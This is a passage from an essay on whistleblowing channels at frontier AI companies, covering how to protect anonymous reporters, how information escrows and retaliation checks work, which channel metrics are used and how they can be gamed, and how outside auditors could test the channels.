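Later work has mostly extended the argument without testing it. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* (2022) describes a second exploratory survey, in which insider risk professionals worried that heavy controls damage trust and drive away valued staff. The article calls the evidence convincing enough to act on now, which seems too generous. CREST's *Counterproductive work behaviour* summarises a 2024 interview study of three incidents at a high-security organisation, in which both too much and too little control damaged trust. No controlled trial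 appears to have measured whether helping reported staff reduces theft or sabotage. A company has other good reasons to help them, but it shouldn't relax its limits on access to model weights because it offers counselling.

### Protecting the person who reports

An anonymous hotline can let a reporter and an investigator exchange messages by giving the reporter a case number and a password. She can log in later from her own phone, read the investigator's questions and answer the ones she wants to, though each answer makes her a little easier to identify.

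Suppose that only four people can open the logs for the skipped test: the engineer, her manager, the researcher who should have run the test, and a colleague who has been on holiday for two weeks. On Tuesday, an anonymous report says that the log is empty, and Compliance asks the manager about it. He knows he didn't send the report, the researcher is unlikely to have reported himself, and the colleague was away. The manager works out in under a minute that it was the engineer, even though the hotline didn't reveal her name. If he has any doubt, he can check the file system to see who opened the log on Monday.

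Compliance could have helped her by pulling the log from a central system without asking the manager, or by requesting the logs for the last 20 launches as part of a routine check. Better encryption wouldn't have helped. The check has to be routine, because if the company's first audit in three years began the day after a report, everyone would know the report had prompted it. The company could also let 50 people read a version of the logs without the dangerous prompts. At the least, the hotline's form should include a question about how many people know the fact, which she would answer before submitting her report.

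In an information escrow, a third party holds a report about a named person and releases it only when somebody else names the same person. This is meant to help people who are afraid of being the only one to complain. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012), and Callisto, an American nonprofit, has used it for reports of sexual assault.

The wait for a second report can bury a problem. Suppose four people have each seen a manager press staff to tick off tests that nobody ran, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With an ordinary channel, the company hears about it with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If all four use an escrow and are no more willing to report than before, at least two of them must file, and the probability falls to

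1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 35%.

The escrow would have to raise each person's chance of filing to about 55% just to get back to 76%. It might do that for harassment, where the first person to complain takes most of the risk. It is a bad choice for concerns about a launch next week, or about a colleague whose distress only one person has noticed. Two vague suspicions can look like corroboration when they come from the same prejudice, so an escrow should accept only reports of specific acts.

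Independent advisers, such as the experts available to insiders through AIWI's Third Opinion service, can help at an earlier stage. An expert can tell the engineer whether a given kind of testing software ever leaves an empty log after a successful run, but not whether anyone ran this test. Legal privilege usually protects what she tells her own lawyer but probably not what she tells an expert, so questions about her contract or documents should go to the lawyer.

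Retaliation may come long after the case closes. OpenAI's check at 30 to 45 days could easily miss a poor annual review or a smaller grant of shares. For about two years, someone outside the reporter's team should compare her ratings, pay, equity and assignments with her earlier record and with her colleagues'. Reviewing the whole team at once would avoid singling her out. AIWI suggests that companies also publish the share of reporters who later leave. An anonymous reporter can't get an individual check, but she could leave her name sealed with an outside hotline firm, which would open it only if she complained of retaliation.

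### When "support" does harm

Managers can use concern for someone's health to get rid of them. Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York police officer, secretly recorded evidence that his precinct was under-reporting crime. In October 2009, senior officers came to his flat and had him taken to a hospital, which held him in a psychiatric ward for six days. An internal police investigation later supported his allegations about the crime figures, and the city settled his lawsuit for $600,000 in 2015.

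In 1994 Congress barred federal agencies from ordering psychiatric testing in retaliation for whistleblowing. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows most other American employers to require medical examinations of current staff only if the examinations are job-related and consistent with business necessity. A company should normally offer help and accept a refusal. If it has specific evidence that someone can't work safely, an independent doctor should examine them and tell the company only whether they are fit for the job and what adjustments they need. Nobody the employee has accused should be involved in ordering the examination.

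Support can also become surveillance. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* recommends more data sharing between departments, including closer work between human resources and insider risk teams. Sharing anonymous survey results is fairly harmless, but if a manager asks kindly about an employee's divorce and the answers affect a risk score, the employee will sensibly say that everything is fine.

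The opposite mistake is to treat serious wrongdoing as a personal problem. The Catholic archdiocese of Boston sent John Geoghan, a priest accused of molesting children, for treatment and then returned him to parish work, where he abused more children. Leaders who prefer a quiet solution can tell themselves that they are being compassionate. At an AI company, the temptation to do this will be greatest when the wrongdoer is a brilliant researcher needed for a launch.

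### When punishment is right

Punishment is right when somebody steals model weights, fakes a safety result, retaliates against a reporter or makes a report they know to be false. It can also be right for recklessness, including continuing to take shortcuts after the company has explained the danger and provided a workable alternative. Hospital staff interviewed for *Grounded accountability in life-and-death high-consequence healthcare settings* (2021) similarly excluded gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts from the protection of a just culture.

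The reported person still deserves a hearing, and an investigator who looks as hard for innocent explanations as for guilty ones. Someone who hasn't been counselling that person should make the decision. An intern and a founder who do the same thing should face the same penalty, or perhaps the founder's should be heavier, since a founder has more power to cause harm and less excuse for not knowing the rules. If a company coaches its stars but dismisses juniors for the same conduct, staff will soon conclude that its just culture exists to protect the stars.

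### Whom should the handlers answer to?

None of this works if the intake team answers to the person being reported. A compliance officer whose boss approved the launch will find it easier to classify the skipped test as a minor paperwork error than as misconduct.

Two proposals from 2023 could give staff a more independent body to contact. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued for a team that checks the company's risk management, reports directly to the board of directors and could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. This team would be the third line of risk management, after the people who build products and the specialists who support and challenge them. Schuett warned that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett,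 Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier considered a similar role for a board that advises on ethics and risk.

No frontier developer's published policy appears to name an internal audit team or an ethics board as a contact for safety concerns. Anthropic comes closest by sending reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have part of what such a channel needs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the board's audit committee to have a procedure for receiving employees' confidential, anonymous concerns about questionable accounting. Staff at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can therefore reach directors if somebody falsifies the accounts. Those companies could let staff use the same procedure to report that nobody ran a safety test, provided the committee also has an adviser who understands what the test was for.

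## How can anyone tell whether a channel works?

If an audit committee goes a year without hearing of a skipped safety test, perhaps nobody skipped one, or perhaps several people noticed one and were afraid to say so. The number of reports is roughly the number of problems staff notice times the share they report. A committee that receives 30 reports a year can't tell from that number alone whether staff noticed 40 problems and reported three-quarters of them, or noticed 300 and reported one in ten.

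Some executives still treat a low number of reports as success. In *Research*, published by NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines, two accounting researchers recall compliance officers telling them that many leadership teams aimed for zero reports. They point out that this goal isn't hard to reach if the company doesn't tell its staff about the channel.

### Do more reports mean more trouble?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. NAVEX supplied the data, which showed what kind of problem each report concerned and how managers handled it, but did not include the text or anyone's name. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although accounting complaints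 are the reason American law requires these channels.

Stubben and Welch found that, after adjusting for other differences between companies, those with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. This fits better with the idea that reports help managers fix problems early than with the idea that more reports mean more wrongdoing.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the research, which covered just over 900 companies. In the following year, companies whose channel use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits, and their settlements cost 8.9% less. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The researchers found no sign that greater use of internal channels led to more reports to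 regulators.

This doesn't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage staff to speak up and avoid getting sued. In the earlier version, companies that used their channels more were also more profitable, and companies with weak corporate governance used theirs less. The researchers could adjust for traits they could measure, but probably not for whether the bosses were decent people. The study also compared companies with each other, so it can't show what happens when one company persuades its staff to report twice as much.

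Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the danger from an AI model, because the people it hurts may never learn that somebody skipped a test. Still, the study is good evidence that a company with many reports isn't necessarily badly run.

Other research offers limited evidence. AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, another seller of reporting software. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their channels had uncovered more than 80% of the loss. But a company can't count losses it never discovered, so the true share is probably lower.

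McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which a manager finds a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside the company. If the reward for reporting outside is very large, the manager may not tell the worker, and reports fall. The model isn't based on data, but it suggests another way that reports can fall without problems becoming rarer. The same might happen at an AI company that let fewer people read its test logs.

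### What to measure, and how to cheat

The largest benchmark is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 **reports per 100 employees**. The middle 80% ranged from 0.3 to 13.6, which is so wide that almost any company could describe its rate as normal. NAVEX also excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports a year, including those where a lack of reports is most worrying.

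The rate depends heavily on which reports a company records. Organisations that logged conversations, emails and letters as well as hotline calls and web forms had a median of 2.36, compared with 1.06 for those that logged only calls and forms. Logging everything is good practice, but a company that has just started doing so could present the resulting increase as a sign of growing trust.

A high **share of anonymous reports** may mean that staff are afraid, or that they trust the company not to trace them. NAVEX's median was 55%, and Safecall (2026), another vendor, reports 56%. A company could lower its share by logging more conversations with managers, which are almost never anonymous. A better sign of trust may be the share of anonymous reporters who come back to read the investigator's questions. The median in NAVEX's data was 31%, up from 26% the year before.

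The **share of reports upheld** was 44% at the median organisation. A very low share could mean that staff misunderstand the rules or that investigators don't look hard enough. NAVEX counts a report as upheld if it was even partly correct, and leaves out cases that closed for lack of information. An investigator could raise the figure by confirming one trivial detail of a serious allegation, or by closing difficult cases for "insufficient information". Companies should also publish how many cases they close that way. They should report retaliation complaints separately, because investigators upheld only 16% of them. Many of these complaints may be mistaken, but retaliation is also hard to prove, so the percentage doesn't show how many were unfounded.

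**Time to close** is a simple measure, but it is easy to fake. The median rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, which could mean that cases were harder or investigators were overworked. Organisations closed between 15% and 25% of reports on the day they arrived, depending on the category. NAVEX warns that many of these were marked closed while another department was still investigating them. For the engineer with the skipped test, a more useful figure would be the share of safety reports that got a decision before the launch.

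To measure **feedback**, a company should ask reporters whether they learned what it had done and whether they would report again. It should also ask people who gave up partway through the process, since they are the most likely to be unhappy. Counting the reporters it replied to on time is less informative, because an automatic monthly email would produce a perfect score.

The most informative measure is probably what happens to people after they report. A company can check how many still work there after a year and how many have been promoted, then compare them with colleagues of the same rank and performance. But a company that wanted a good result could wait until the year was up before pushing someone out, pay her to resign and call it voluntary, or keep her on with nothing interesting to do.

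All these measures miss the people who never report, so a company also needs **staff surveys**. The most useful questions are whether someone saw a problem in the past year that they thought they should report, and whether they reported it. The answers give a rough estimate of the share of problems that reach the channel. The company should break the results down by rank, because an average could hide the fact that interns report nothing while directors report often. Managers can spoil a survey by hinting at the answers they want, and staff who doubt that it is anonymous will give safe answers. An outside organisation should run the survey and withhold results for very small groups.

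A company that ties managers' bonuses to any of these figures should expect them to improve whether or not the channel does.

### A company of 3,000

An AI company with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year at NAVEX's overall median, but small organisations push that median up. For organisations with 2,500 to 5,999 employees, the 2025 median was 1.01 reports per 100 employees. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) gives 0.92 for the year before. The category closest to a skipped model test is "product quality and safety", which makes up 0.69% of all reports.

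| What the company would receive | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 3,000 × 1.01 ÷ 100 | About 30 |
| Reports with a name attached | 30 × 45% | About 14 |
| Product safety reports at the benchmark share | 30 × 0.69% | 0.2, or one every five years |
| Product safety reports if they are ten times as common | 30 × 6.9% | About 2 |
| Product safety reports upheld, at the overall median rate | 2 × 44% | About 1 |

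These are a vendor's figures for its own clients, many of them shops, hospitals and banks. Safety concerns should make up a larger share of reports at an AI company than at those clients, but the factor of ten is only a guess.

With so few reports, chance can explain most changes from year to year. If safety reports arrive independently at an average of two a year, a year with none has a probability of e⁻², or about 14%, and so does a year with four or more. A director who sees the number drop from four to none can't conclude that the company has become safer or that staff have become more frightened.

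Figures on what happens to reporters have the same problem. Suppose 15% of all staff leave each year, and four of the 14 named reporters leave. That is nearly twice the usual rate, but even without retaliation there is about a one in seven chance that at least four would leave. The company would need several years of data to detect anything except blatant retaliation. In the meantime, someone independent should investigate each of the four departures.

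Small numbers can also expose people. If the company publishes the number of safety reports from each team, and one of the two reports came from a release team of 12, that team's manager will remember who was asking about test logs. Hiding that team's figure doesn't help if the company publishes the total and every other team's figure, because anyone can work out the missing number. The dates of reports or a detailed description of the outcome could identify the reporter too.

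It would be safer to publish a single company-wide total of safety reports over three years, with a general description of what changed as a result. But if all six reports came from the release team, that total would hide a serious problem there. A director or outside auditor should therefore see the unpublished breakdown by team.

### Publishing the policy, then the results

A company reaches level 1 on AIWI's transparency scale by publishing its policy, and level 2 by also publishing evidence of how well the channel works. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports received and resolved, summaries of outcomes, retaliation complaints, and surveys of whether staff know about the channel and trust it. It also wants companies to publish what they have changed after reviewing the system, ideally with the results of a regular outside audit. Because the scale measures only openness, even a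 company with poor results has a reason to take part.

No AI company appears to have reached level 2 by early December 2026. AIWI found no performance indicators in OpenAI's January 2026 policy, and no commitment to report regularly on the channel to the board, staff or the public.

Anthropic has come closest to level 2. In its policy, it promises "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews" of whether it complies with the policy, and AIWI notes that it informally gave some information about the channel's use during a review with METR. If Anthropic regularly published figures, it would be the first AI company at level 2.

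Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored all eight companies it assessed zero for tracking outcomes, timeliness, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction, though some may track these privately. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

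Regulators haven't pushed AI companies much further. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, gives publishing the whistleblower policy, which corresponds to level 1, as an example of a healthy risk culture. California's SB 53 requires the attorney general to produce a yearly report, starting in 2027, with anonymised totals of the reports that covered employees make to that office. Those totals won't include concerns that staff raise only inside their company.

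### Tests an outsider could run

A company chooses which figures to publish, so an outsider needs to check some of them against the original files. If a company receives 30 reports a year, an auditor could read every closed case. She would compare what the reporter wrote with what the investigator looked into, because a report that "nobody ran the test" can end up being investigated as "the paperwork was late". She should look hardest at cases that were closed on the first day or for lack of information. If the company said it had fixed a problem, she should check that it did.

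Companies will reasonably worry about showing these files to a stranger. The auditor would need to sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the company's premises, with names removed from the files where possible. If lawyers withhold some files as privileged, she should publish how many. The company will normally pay her, so the board, rather than the compliance team whose work she is checking, should appoint her. AIWI offers companies free help finding an auditor.

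An outsider can also send **test reports**. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about possible misconduct. About a fifth had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a wrong email address. A company could find these faults quickly by testing its own hotline, so these companies probably had not done so.

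At an AI company, a tester could report that nobody had run a required test on an invented model. She would then time how long the report took to reach someone who could delay a launch, and check whether her name was passed on with it. At least one director should know about the exercise, and the report shouldn't accuse a real person. The exercise tests how the company handles a report, but it can't show whether a real engineer would have dared to send one.

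To learn about that, a company could plant a harmless problem and see who reports it, much as MITRE's psychologists did with their fake recruiter. For example, it could leave an obvious gap in the test log of a practice launch that 20 people work on. The company would then know exactly how many people could have seen the problem, which it never knows with real problems. It should tell staff in advance that it sometimes does this, and never use the results against anyone who kept quiet. But if it runs too many exercises, an engineer who sees a real gap might assume it is another drill.

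Departing employees can say what problems they saw but didn't report. The interviewer should come from outside the company and approach everyone who leaves, because volunteers will include too many people with a grievance. Some departing employees may hold back because they still own shares or need a reference, so it would be worth asking them again a year later.

The state law SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but an auditor could check the dates in the case files against its deadlines for updating people who report concerns and informing directors. Where a law does require an audit of a company's safety framework, the auditor may never open a whistleblowing file unless the law or the framework mentions the channel. That audit could still reveal a lot about the channel, because the auditor can find problems that nobody reported. If she finds five skipped tests and staff reported only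 one, she should ask the people who worked on the other four what they knew and why they said nothing.
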